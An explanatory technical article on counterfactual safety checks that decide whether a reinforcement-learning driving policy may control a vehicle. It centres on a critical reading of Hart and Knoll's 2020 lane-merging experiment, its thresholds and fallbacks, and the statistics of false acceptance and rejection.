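# Counterfactual Safety Checks Before a Reinforcement-Learning Driving Policy Runs

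## What the safety check is made of

A counterfactual safety check is a procedure for deciding whether a driving program that learned its own behaviour may control a vehicle. Before the program takes over, software estimates how it would perform in situations that have not happened, such as a neighbouring driver braking without warning. If the estimated risk is low enough, the program drives; otherwise, a simpler or older system does. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) sets out this procedure for a simulated highway merge. Related checks now run either repeatedly inside a moving vehicle or once for each new version of a company's software.

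The driving program is a *policy*, a function that turns what a vehicle observes into driving actions. It is the *policy under test* until it is either allowed or forbidden to drive.

### Learning to drive from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy receives a *state*, a description of the situation such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It puts out an *action*, such as a steering rate and an acceleration, and gets back a number, the *reward*. Engineers write the reward so that progress and comfort raise it and collisions lower it. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

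$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Nobody tells the policy what the right action would have been.

Training a driving policy by reinforcement learning takes millions of interactions, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). An untrained policy crashes often, so training happens in simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80% relied on "model-free" methods, which learn from experience without building an explicit model of how traffic evolves. Such a policy contains no forecast that an engineer could extract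 and inspect. Engineers have to run the policy to predict what it will do next.

A high average reward is weak evidence of safety, partly because successful merges can offset a collision. Hart and Knoll gave their policy 10 points for completing a merge and took away 10 for a collision. If we ignore the smaller reward terms and discounting, a policy that merges 99 times in 100 attempts and crashes once averages 9.8 points. A policy that merges 98 times and twice fails to find a gap, but never crashes, has the same average, so training would not favor it over the first.

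The average also covers only the traffic in which the policy practised. Many recent driving policies learn through *self-play*, training against copies of themselves so that the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as they do (*TerraZero*, 2026). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies that its authors trained this way and hope to deploy in Tartu, Estonia. These policies negotiated intersections without collisions in the authors' own scenarios, but on two outside benchmarks they fell short of Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that inspired them. The likely causes included ignored stop signs, a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation. For example, if every car in training runs the same accommodating policy, a gap tends to open when a car merges, and the policy can score very well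 without ever practising against a driver who keeps the gap shut.

### A gate for one merge

Suppose a car is on a motorway slip road and the learned policy is about to steer it into a gap ahead of a delivery van, which has left enough room so far. A *gate* is the whole system that decides whether the policy may go ahead. Its designers have to choose the evaluation, the threshold, the fallback and the timing.

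The evaluation estimates risk. One way to do this is to copy the current scene into a simulator several times and have the van brake in one copy, hold its speed in another and accelerate in a third. Each copy is a *counterfactual world*. The policy under test drives the merging car in all of them, and the software counts the collisions.

The *threshold* is the highest estimated risk at which the policy may still run. If the merge ends in a crash in one of the three worlds, a threshold of zero blocks it and a threshold of 0.4 allows it. A threshold that is too high lets through merges that end in harm (*false acceptance*), while one that is too low blocks merges that would have gone well (*false rejection*).

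The *fallback* is whatever drives after a refusal, here perhaps a simple controller that stays in its lane and slows down. It needs checking as carefully as the policy, because a car that brakes too late near the end of a slip road is in danger under any controller. Control engineers have worked out precise conditions for safety in a mechanism similar to the gate, the *safety filter*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and a scheme for intervening. The filter keeps a system safe indefinitely if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor, and the fallback's own actions pass the monitor. The guarantee therefore depends on the fallback and holds however bad the learned policy is.

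The older Simplex architecture uses the same idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as an unverified high-performance controller, a verified backup and a verified switch between them. The backup need not drive as well as the controller it replaces. A check can also refuse a command without handing over control completely. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) includes a filter that measures how much room would remain if the vehicle started braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter mixes braking into the policy's command at a fixed ratio.

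The timing of a check affects what its other parts can do. A *moment-by-moment check* runs in the vehicle and repeats during the merge. Each pass covers only the next second or few seconds and must finish before the gap changes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for physical machines, therefore calls for evidence about the timing of learned permission checks as well as their calibration and coverage.

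A *release check* happens once, before a software version goes on the road. Engineers test the new version on a large collection of merges and other situations, and if it misses the threshold, the older version stays in service. They can run computations for weeks, but they cannot know which vans the car will meet, so their verdict has to hold for merges that nobody simulated. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that a release decision should rest on a safety case (a documented argument with its evidence) for the complete configuration, not only the policy, since a new camera or a firmware update can invalidate the evidence.

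### Three procedures under one name

"Counterfactual evaluation" means estimating how a policy would perform under conditions or choices that did not occur. Authors use the term for quite different kinds of work. The section on counterfactual evaluation in *XMind* (2026), a paper on driving with language models, covers sorting avoidable from unavoidable planning failures, scoring candidate trajectories with a reward model, and producing corrective training data. Three procedures matter for safety gates.

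The merge example used forward simulation, which starts from the present scene, changes how other drivers behave and runs the next few seconds. The simulation is *closed-loop*, meaning the policy's actions change what happens next. Test engineers can also start from a recorded scene. *CounterScene* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, alters a recorded merge in which a vehicle from a side road had yielded. In the altered version, that vehicle cuts in and forces the *ego vehicle*, the one under test, into an emergency stop.

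*Off-policy evaluation* uses logs of an older policy's driving to estimate how a new policy would have done in its place. Engineers can take records of thousands of merges and give more weight to those that resemble the new policy's choices, without simulating anything. The term "counterfactual evaluation" is also used for this method outside driving, as in *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021). The method is most useful where a live trial would be impractical or unethical (*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, 2025). But the logs must contain the relevant behaviour. If the old policy never moved in ahead of a close van, engineers can't use its logs to judge how that move would turn out. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) note in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that reweighting can be useless when the old policy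 never did what the new one would do, however much data there is.

Replay simulates a recorded event with a different driver, human or software. The driverless-taxi company Waymo uses it to study moments when a human test operator took over from the software. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Daniel Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the software had stayed in control. In 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, they counted 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Replay can also test newer software on an old event, but Schwall and colleagues based their published figures on the version that had been driving at the time. Engineers had already used those events to improve later versions, so good results from later versions could have been misleading.

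A replay can replace the original driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, put Waymo's software and a reference model of human driving into reconstructed fatal collisions. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated vehicles still entered, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the human model reduced it by 84%.

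### Intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "counterfactual" more narrowly than most of this literature. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another. Intervention concerns what happens if someone sets a variable to a chosen value, as in "What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" A counterfactual question concerns something that has already happened, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Its answer must be consistent with the known fact that the headache went away.

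For the merge, the intervention is

$$P(\text{collision} \mid do(\text{van accelerates}),\ \text{scene so far}),$$

where $do$ marks a behaviour that the analyst imposes on the van. Now suppose the merge is over. The van held its speed, and the car got in with a metre to spare. Would the two have collided if the policy had moved half a second later? Answering this takes three steps. *Abduction* infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, for instance how attentive the van's driver was. The *action* step changes the policy's move and leaves those circumstances alone. *Prediction* then runs the scene again.

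Waymo gave an answer of this kind after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's model puts the impact speed for a fully attentive human at about 14 mph. A preliminary report from the US accident investigator, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms the 17 mph and reports minor injuries. Much of the counterfactual, including where and when the child appeared, comes from the recorded event, but the human response comes from Waymo's model. The comparison places the human "in this same situation", which seems to include the approach at 17 mph, so it leaves open whether a careful driver would have gone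 more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a prediction loses when it ignores the observed outcome. The paper studies world models, which generate video of how a driving scene will continue and which their developers often present as counterfactual simulators. In one case, a red car emerges from a side street just after the model's input ends. When prompted to generate the same episode with the ego vehicle accelerating, the model produces a fluent video without the red car. Zhang and colleagues built 186 such cases in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same world and record the true counterfactual outcome. On a scale from 0 (the prediction omits the event) to 1 (it reproduces the event), two models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall. With evidence from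 the recorded outcome added, they scored between 0.64 and 0.70. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts for the single second in question, so the experiment isolates the effect of the missing evidence and does not test how well a model predicts drivers' reactions.

By this standard, forward simulation with replaced behaviours is an intervention, even when it is called counterfactual. Hart and Knoll point out that they collect collision probabilities directly in simulation and do not need to infer them from observed data. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and agrees that the boundary between the two is questionable. There is still a practical difference, which is whether the calculation uses an observed outcome.

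Buesing and colleagues show that if the model of the world is perfect, counterfactual answers averaged over many recorded episodes agree with simulation from scratch. With an imperfect model, the two can differ. Inferring the hidden circumstances from real episodes rules out combinations that never occur in reality, which can correct some of the model's bias. Replay has part of this benefit until the simulated car departs from what the recorded car did. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian where the human operator did not, the driver behind would probably have slowed too. Schwall and colleagues have to model that reaction, and they call their results "informative, but not definitive".

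A moment-by-moment check runs before the merge happens, so it has no outcome to learn from. Its result depends on the simulator and on the alternatives that someone chose to simulate. If the van accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it is 1.5 metres ahead of where a steady speed would have taken it after one second, and 13.5 metres ahead after three. The same behaviour may therefore leave the gap open in a short simulation and close it in a longer one. The check considers a van changing lanes only if a designer included lane changes among the alternatives. The estimated risk that the gate compares with its threshold also depends on those alternatives. A crash in one of three simulated worlds gives an estimated risk of 0.33, but this is the actual probability of a crash only if van drivers accelerate in a third of such merges.

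## The lane-merging experiment of 2020

Hart and Knoll's gate tests the learned policy in a short, fixed list of simulated worlds, in each of which one nearby vehicle brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. They tried the gate on a policy that had crashed in almost half of its merges, and at the strictest threshold they recorded no collisions. The published figures make it hard to tell how much of that improvement came from the gate.

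### Twelve worlds from one scene

The check starts from a copy of the current traffic scene. The software picks the $K$ vehicles nearest to the ego vehicle and makes one counterfactual world for every pairing of a vehicle with one of $M$ replacement policies. In that world the chosen vehicle follows the replacement policy, the other vehicles keep the behaviour that the simulator already assumes for them, and the learned policy drives the ego vehicle. The software runs each world forward for a fixed time and notes whether the ego vehicle collides. Averaging the outcomes gives an estimated collision probability,

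$$P_C = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the ego vehicle collides in the world where vehicle $i$ follows policy $j$, and 0 if it does not. The threshold is a limit called $\rho_{max}$, and the learned policy drives only if $P_C$ is at or below it.

The replacement policies in the experiment are three constant accelerations: −2, 0 and 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to move left into a gap ahead of a van, with three other cars nearby. Four vehicles and three policies make 12 worlds, which might end like this:

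| Vehicle with the replaced policy | Brakes | Holds its speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, same lane | clear | clear | clear |
| Car behind, same lane | clear | clear | clear |
| Car ahead, left lane | clear | clear | clear |
| Van behind the gap, left lane | clear | clear | collision |

Here $P_C$ is 1/12, or about 0.083, so a limit of zero blocks the merge and a limit of 0.1 allows it. Since $P_C$ can only change in steps of 1/12, limits of 0.01 and 0.08 allow the same merges.

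Any limit above zero can allow a merge even when one of the worlds ends in a fatal crash. The van's driver may be speeding up to close the gap, which makes a crash nearly certain, but the world in which the van accelerates still counts as only one in twelve. With four more harmless cars in range, there would be 24 worlds and $P_C$ would fall to 0.042, so a limit of 0.05 would allow a merge that it had blocked before, even though the van is just as dangerous. Some worlds may also be duplicates. If all four vehicles are already driving at a steady speed, the four worlds in the "holds its speed" column are identical.

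These problems disappear at a limit of zero, because a single collision then blocks the policy. In the doctoral thesis that followed, *Learning, Evaluating and Optimizing Behavior Policies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hart (2021) dropped the average and suggested finding the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other object across all the worlds, and running the policy only if that distance stays above a safety margin. Hart's reason is that nobody knows how the other drivers will behave, so "a counterfactual world could well be the actual world". The distance test is also stricter than a collision count with a limit of zero. If the van stops 20 centimetres short in one world, $P_C$ stays at zero, but a one-metre margin blocks the merge.

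### A weak policy and a strict limit

The experiment ran in BARK, an open simulator for developing and comparing models of driver behaviour. Bernhard, Esterle and colleagues (2020) explain in *BARK* that road tests are costly and that difficult traffic scenes are hard to find and reproduce. Hart was one of the simulator's four lead authors.

Hart and Knoll trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that uses two kinds of neural network. The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow them. Training raises

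$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how widely the policy $\pi$ spreads its choices in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much that spread is worth. The bonus encourages the policy to keep trying different gaps instead of settling early on one habit. The discount factor was 0.995 and each simulation step lasted 0.2 seconds, so a merge ten seconds away still counted for 7.8 of its 10 points. The policy had little to gain from hurrying.

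The trained policy merged poorly, reaching its goal in 32% of episodes and colliding in 48%. The remaining 20% ended in neither, presumably because the car ran out of time or left the road.

Hart and Knoll then applied the gate to this policy, simulated each counterfactual world for one second, and ran 250 episodes for each value of $\rho_{max}$. With $\rho_{max}$ set to zero, the learned policy drove 76% of the time and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of cases. There were no collisions, though zero in 250 episodes is still compatible with a true collision rate of just over 1%.

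The paper shows results for looser limits only as a plotted curve, without giving numbers in the text. At a limit of 1, the gate by definition can never block the policy, so the policy drives all the time and the results should return to 32% success and 48% collisions. Below that, the results can change only where the limit crosses a possible value of $P_C$. With 12 worlds, $P_C$ has only 13 possible values, so a smooth curve would falsely suggest fine control.

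### A heatmap of influence

The same simulations also show which vehicles influence which. Hart and Knoll display this as a heatmap. Each row is a vehicle whose policy the software replaced, each column is a vehicle that might respond, and the colour of each cell shows how far the replacement displaced the responding vehicle.

Hart's thesis gives a formula for a later version of the heatmap. In slightly simplified notation, the influence of vehicle $i$ on vehicle $k$ is

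$$\Delta_{i \to k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert x_k^{(i,j)} - x_k \big\rVert,$$

where $x_k$ is the path of vehicle $k$ when nobody's policy changes and $x_k^{(i,j)}$ is its path when vehicle $i$ follows policy $j$. Take the van again and look only at positions after one second. If it was cruising, acceleration puts it 1 metre ahead of its original path, braking puts it 1 metre behind, and holding its speed changes nothing. Its own displacement averages 0.67 metres. A car following the van would slow down or speed up in response and show a smaller displacement. A car far ahead would show none.

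In a scene from the thesis, cars had the most influence on the ones following them, and replacing the policies of two neighbours shifted the ego vehicle's path. This pattern is expected, since most of the heatmap describes the simulator's own driver models. Only the ego vehicle's column describes the learned policy. Hart suggests that an empty cell there could be a warning, because a policy that does not respond to a nearby car may be dangerous. It could also mean that no response was necessary within the simulated second. An engineer has to look at the scene to tell which is the case.

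*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) discusses Hart and Knoll's method under causal reasoning, and the label fits the heatmap. A replacement policy that ignores its surroundings makes cause and effect easy to trace. If the van accelerates regardless of traffic and another car moves, the van's acceleration caused the movement. But the decision to let the policy drive depends only on collisions, not on the heatmap, and using drivers who ignore their surroundings causes problems for that decision.

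### One second and one vehicle at a time

In one second, accelerating or braking at 2 metres per second squared moves a car only 1 metre from where it would be at constant speed. Any one vehicle's position therefore differs by at most 2 metres between counterfactual worlds, which is less than half the length of a typical car. Hart and Knoll treat good performance across these worlds as a sign that the policy generalises to situations unlike those in training, but a policy can also perform well because the differences in position are too small to matter.

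An earlier version of the paper, titled *Using Counterfactual Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, used a longer time horizon. It includes a picture of several simulated worlds after four seconds, by which time a collision has occurred in one of them. In four seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared moves a car 16 metres from where it would have been at constant speed.

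Repeating a one-second check during the merge partly makes up for the short horizon, because each check starts from the cars' current positions. The fallback must still be able to avoid a collision with one second's warning. If the ego vehicle is closing on a car ahead at $v$ metres per second and would hit it in one second, the gap is $v$ metres, and braking immediately at $v/2$ metres per second squared avoids the collision. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, it needs to brake at 2, which is gentle. At 15 metres per second, as when a car on a motorway approaches a queue, it needs 7.5, which is close to the limit on a dry road. The merges in Hart's thesis start with every car at 9 to 11 metres per second, so closing speeds are low and one second may often be enough. Braking does not help, however, if the van is approaching from behind and the ego vehicle is already halfway into its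 lane.

Simulating for longer can produce unrealistic crashes, because the replacement drivers do not react to other cars. BARK's *Behavior Models*, part of the simulator's documentation, states that its simplest model makes no collision checks, so cars at different speeds can run into each other. A van that accelerates blindly for five seconds travels 25 metres further than it would have at a steady speed and hits anything in the way. A gate that counted such crashes would reject many merges that a real driver would have made room for by easing off the accelerator. Hart reports in the thesis that non-reactive policies tend to cause collisions over longer horizons.

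One remedy is to use replacement drivers that do react. The thesis tests this with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that accelerates a simulated car towards its desired speed and brakes to keep a chosen time gap to the car in front. Hart set that gap to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 seconds to produce increasingly aggressive drivers. These drivers avoid the pointless crashes, but they can also make the policy look safer than it is. If the ego vehicle cuts in too closely and the simulated van brakes in time, the check records no collision. Self-play training has the same weakness, because the other cars' cooperation can hide a policy's mistakes.

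The list of alternatives is also narrow, because each one changes only one vehicle's behaviour. Suppose the gap has 1.5 metres to spare. If either the van accelerates or the car ahead in the left lane brakes, the gap shrinks by a metre within the second, and a policy that adjusts its position can still fit. If both happen together, the gap shrinks by 2 metres and the ego vehicle no longer fits. None of the 12 worlds includes both events, so all 12 would be clear and $P_C$ would be zero.

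The software would need $3^4 = 81$ worlds to cover every combination of three accelerations for four vehicles, and 6,561 worlds for eight. The method in the earlier version of the paper avoided this growth by sampling. In each world, it gave all the other vehicles randomly chosen driving styles, and the designers could choose how many worlds to run. These vehicles all followed the intelligent driver model, with time gaps between 1 and 5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, those gaps correspond to following distances of roughly 17 to 77 metres, including the model's 2-metre minimum spacing.

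Sampling can catch the squeeze between two vehicles, but only if it draws the right pair of styles. Hart argues in the thesis that a moving car cannot simulate enough random worlds for statistically significant results, and prefers a fixed list of deviations that engineers choose in advance. A fixed list is quicker and gives the same result every time. The lists in these experiments leave out hard braking and neighbours who change lanes, though the method could include both. Hart presents this selectiveness partly as an advantage over checks that allow for everything other drivers may legally do, which can leave the car very little room to move.

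The test conditions were also easier than those on a real road. The counterfactual worlds and the "actual" traffic ran in the same simulator, where the software had the exact position of every vehicle and a model of every driver. A car on a motorway would have to estimate both before it could simulate a counterfactual world.

### Which controller made the merges?

Hart and Knoll do not state how often the check repeats, but their results are difficult to explain if it runs only once per merge. Without the check, the learned policy would crash in about 120 of 250 episodes. An execution rate of 76% would then mean that the policy drove in 190 episodes and was blocked in 60. Even if all 60 blocked episodes would have ended in a crash, about 60 crashes would remain among the other 190, yet Hart and Knoll recorded none. Either the check repeated during each merge, or the figures for the policy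 without the check come from different traffic or a different stage of training.

A repeated check makes the collision figure believable, because the fallback could hold the car in its lane while the van was too close, and the policy could merge a few seconds later, once all the simulated worlds were clear. The 76% would then be a share of driving time, not of merges, and the gate would have worked mainly by delaying merges that the policy would otherwise have made too early.

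Waiting does not fully explain the success rate, though. The ungated policy succeeded in 32% of episodes and crashed in 48%. If the gate had turned every crash into a successful merge and changed nothing else, the success rate would have been 80%. To reach 99.8%, nearly all the episodes that had previously ended without a merge or a crash must have succeeded too. It is not obvious how a gate that checks only for collisions could cause that.

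The fallback might have completed some or even most of the merges, depending on which model it was. Hart and Knoll describe it in one place as a lane-following model, which cannot reach a goal in the next lane. In that case, the learned policy would deserve the credit for every completed merge. Elsewhere they name MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), a standard simulator model that can change lanes and so could have completed merges without the learned policy.

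The paper doesn't report a control in which the fallback, MOBIL, drives all 250 episodes alone, which would have shown how much the learned policy contributed. If MOBIL alone had reached the goal without a collision 99% of the time, the learned policy would have contributed almost nothing, and the gate would only have kept a bad policy from driving. If MOBIL alone had mostly failed, the combination would be much more impressive, because it would have produced safe merges from a policy that crashed half the time.

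The earlier version of the paper described the fallback more clearly. If the check refused the learned policy, the car followed the intelligent driver model in its own lane, even though this meant it would not reach its goal. Loosening the limit therefore raised the success rate, since the learned policy drove more often. The policy was also much better to begin with, at 82.6% success and 17.6% collisions (the two figures add up to slightly more than 100%). With a single check per episode, that policy could in principle drive in 76% of episodes without a crash, which would cap the success rate at 76%.

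The earlier version also did not measure whether the fallback was safe. It counted refused episodes as collision-free "by definition". If the final paper kept that convention, part of its 0% collision rate is an assumption. The final text attributes that rate to "the policy", which leaves unclear whether it includes crashes under the fallback at all. This is worth checking because, in the dense merging scene in Hart's thesis, a car that only brakes cannot avoid a collision from some starting positions if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can.

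A smaller problem is that a success rate of 99.8% is impossible for 250 episodes, since one failure gives 99.6% and no failures gives 100%. It is also impossible for the 190 episodes in which the policy would have driven under a single check. Two runs of 250 episodes with one failure between them would give 99.8%, as would 998 successes in 1,000, the number of scenarios in the earlier version. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the main result, but it means the paper's description of the test is incomplete.

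### What the thesis and the released software add

In the thesis version of the method, Hart derives new counterfactual worlds at every 0.2-second time step, so the check runs five times a second. With 12 worlds and a one-second horizon, the computer simulates 60 steps for every step the car takes. In a summary of the thesis, Hart proposes using the check as the switch in a Simplex architecture, which relies on a verified backup. The 2020 results don't support relying on the fallback this much, because they include no separate evidence about it.

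Hart's thesis applies the check to one scene, once with non-reactive replacements and once with reactive ones. In both cases the learned policy avoids a collision in every counterfactual world, so neither shows a refusal or a handover to the fallback. Hart did not repeat the 2020 experiment, and the thesis cites the 2020 paper for the claim that the gate reduces collisions.

Hart's thesis provides good evidence that changes in other drivers' behaviour matter. Hart trained several policies among drivers who kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds, then tested them among drivers who kept shorter gaps. A 20% reduction made little difference. At 40%, the success rate of the smaller of two conventional neural networks fell by almost 40 percentage points, while two graph neural networks, which explicitly represent the vehicles and the relations between them, lost only a few points. At 60%, all of them did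 considerably worse. The thesis does not report testing the gate under these conditions, which could have shown whether it refused the policies more often as the traffic became more aggressive and whether it refused them in the right episodes.

The released software does not supply the missing details. BARK-ML, the simulator's machine-learning extension, lists the 2020 paper among its publications on an earlier release page, *Machine Learning Applied to Autonomous Driving*. A later page, *Gym Environments and Agents for Autonomous Driving*, describes a ready-made merging scene in which MOBIL controls all the other cars. Researchers can use the scene to train and test their own merging policies, but the page does not describe the counterfactual check, how often it ran or which fallback it used.

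The most useful comparison in the thesis is between networks driving without a gate in a dense merging scene. A conventional network with layers the same size as the 2020 policy's succeeded in 39.7% of 2,000 episodes, while the larger graph network succeeded in 98.1%. All the other episodes ended in collisions. A smaller graph network's success rate rose from 44.1% to more than 90% when Hart rewarded it for getting closer to the target lane and removed a reward term for speed. The traffic may not match that of the 2020 experiment, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but better training could also have achieved much of what the gate appeared to achieve.

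A policy that crashes in 1.9% of dense merges still needs a safety check, but its low crash rate makes checking harder. Suppose a gate made one decision per merge and rejected this policy 24% of the time, as the 2020 gate did with the policy it checked. At most 1.9 of those 24 percentage points could be merges that would have ended in a crash, so more than nine in ten rejections would be false.

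## How the threshold sets the remaining risk

Engineers can judge a gate as they would a medical test, by its rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The risk of the whole system also depends on what happens after a refusal:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{accept})\,P(\text{crash}\mid\text{accept}) + P(\text{reject})\,P(\text{crash}\mid\text{fallback}).$$

The last probability applies to the situations the gate rejects, not to average traffic. A fallback that never crashes on an open road may crash when it takes over beside a van that is closing the gap. A stricter threshold usually shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

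### The same gate with two policies

In the 2020 experiment, 48% of merges ended in a crash when the policy drove without a gate. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 merges with that policy behind a gate, and with a much better policy behind the same gate. In both cases, the gate rejects 95% of the merges that would end in a crash and 10% of the safe ones. Those two rejection rates are invented, because Hart and Knoll published neither.

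| | 48% of merges unsafe | 1% of merges unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, rejected | 4,560 | 95 |
| Unsafe, accepted | 240 | 5 |
| Safe, rejected | 520 | 990 |
| Safe, accepted | 4,680 | 8,910 |

With the weak policy, the 240 false acceptances are 2.4% of all merges and 4.9% of the merges that the gate allowed. The 4.9% figure is the risk for a passenger whose car has just received permission to merge.

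With the better policy, only 5 merges in 10,000 are false acceptances, but 990 of the 1,085 rejections (91%) are false alarms, compared with 10% for the weak policy. The gate's error rates are the same in both columns. The better policy proposes fewer unsafe merges for the gate to catch and more safe ones for it to reject by mistake, so an engineer who judges the gate by the share of its rejections that were justified will think it is getting worse whenever the policy improves.

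The fallback also matters more when the policy is good. If the fallback crashes in 1% of rejected merges, it adds about 51 crashes to the weak policy's 240 and about 11 to the better policy's 5. If it crashes in 10% of them, the better policy and the fallback together crash about 114 times in 10,000 merges, compared with 100 for the same policy without the gate.

In practice, the gate's error rates may also change. The failures that remain after more training are probably ones the training simulator rarely produces. A gate that uses the same simulator could easily miss more than 5% of them.

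### A threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy crashes, $C$ the cost of a crash and $F$ the cost of falling back, such as a delay or a missed exit. If the fallback never crashes, the policy should drive when $pC < F$, so the threshold is $F/C$. If a delay costs $2 and a crash costs $200,000, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

If the fallback crashes with probability $q$, refusing the policy costs $F + qC$, and the rule becomes

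$$p < q + \frac{F}{C}.$$

With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to 11 in 100,000. A more dangerous fallback justifies a more permissive threshold. Near the end of a slip road, where $q$ rises as the road runs out, a fixed threshold may reject a mediocre merge in favour of something worse. (If the two kinds of crash differ in severity, each needs its own cost.)

The value of $q$ also depends on how early the fallback starts and how it stops the car. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues' 2024 study of minimum-risk manoeuvres, which bring an automated car to a safe state after a fault. In that study, both the timing and the stopping strategy affected safety.

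A cost-based threshold needs a fine-grained estimate of $p$. A collision count over 12 simulated worlds is too coarse to separate a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The estimate also has to be calibrated: crashes should follow about 70% of the predictions of 0.7. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a collision predictor for simulated robot manipulation, with and without a training term that rewards calibration. Without that term, the predictor ranked dangerous actions above safe ones almost as well, scoring 0.87 instead of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew from 4 to 14 percentage points. Engineers could still find a workable threshold for the uncalibrated predictor by experiment, but they could not calculate one from costs.

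### What no collisions can prove

Suppose a system crashes with probability $p$ in each episode and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no crash in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

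This is the *rule of three*. For the 250 collision-free episodes of 2020, it gives an upper bound of 1.2%. A system that crashed at that rate would complete 250 episodes without a crash about one time in twenty. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100,000, the first threshold calculated above, would take 300,000 episodes without a crash.

The limit applies to the policy and fallback together. If the gate had accepted the policy in only half of the episodes, the policy would have driven 125 clean episodes, and the limit for accepted merges would be 2.4%.

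Repeating the same test situations adds less evidence than testing the same number of new ones. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several safety filters on cruise-control policies that had finished training. Each filter adjusts a command if it would leave too small a gap to the car ahead, and brakes as hard as it can if it finds no acceptable command. The unfiltered policies collided in 904 of 2,400 simulated drives, and the filtered ones never collided. If the 2,400 drives were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the collision rate at 0.125%, but they came from 12 controllers that all faced the same 200 starting situations. If the situation largely determines the outcome, the limit is closer to 3/200, or 1.5%.

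### Eighteen thousand checks an hour

A check that runs every 0.2 seconds runs 18,000 times an hour. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false acceptance, false acceptances will average 1.8 per hour. If the errors were independent, 83% of hours would contain at least one.

Consecutive checks are not independent, because the scene hardly changes in 0.2 seconds. If every error persists for nine checks, the average is still 1.8 errors per hour, but they occur in clusters of nine. There are then 0.2 clusters per hour, so only about 18% of hours contain any errors.

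Assuming independence can also make a gate look much safer than it is. If one check misses 5% of unsafe merges, five independent checks would all miss the same merge only about 3 times in 10 million. But if the van is about to change lanes and the designers left lane changes out of the simulated alternatives, all five checks will miss the unsafe merge for the same reason.

Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of clustering. Their filter predicts the situation 0.1 seconds ahead. They used 500 steps of ordinary cruising to set a limit that the prediction error should stay within at least 90% of the time. In a separate test on single steps, 97% of errors stayed within the limit. If errors were independent at that rate, about 5% of 100-step drives would stay within the limit at every step. The actual share was 47.5%, but none of the 250-step or 500-step drives did.

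This pattern arose because the lead car braked. The prediction assumed that it would hold its speed, so when it braked at 4 metres per second squared, the predicted speed was wrong by 0.4 metres per second after one step, well above the limit of about 0.09. The lead car started braking after 8 seconds in one scenario and after 10 in the other, so only about half of the 10-second drives included any braking. In retrospect, allowing for three possible accelerations of the lead car would have kept all 120 inspected drives within the limit, but the scenarios used these same accelerations.

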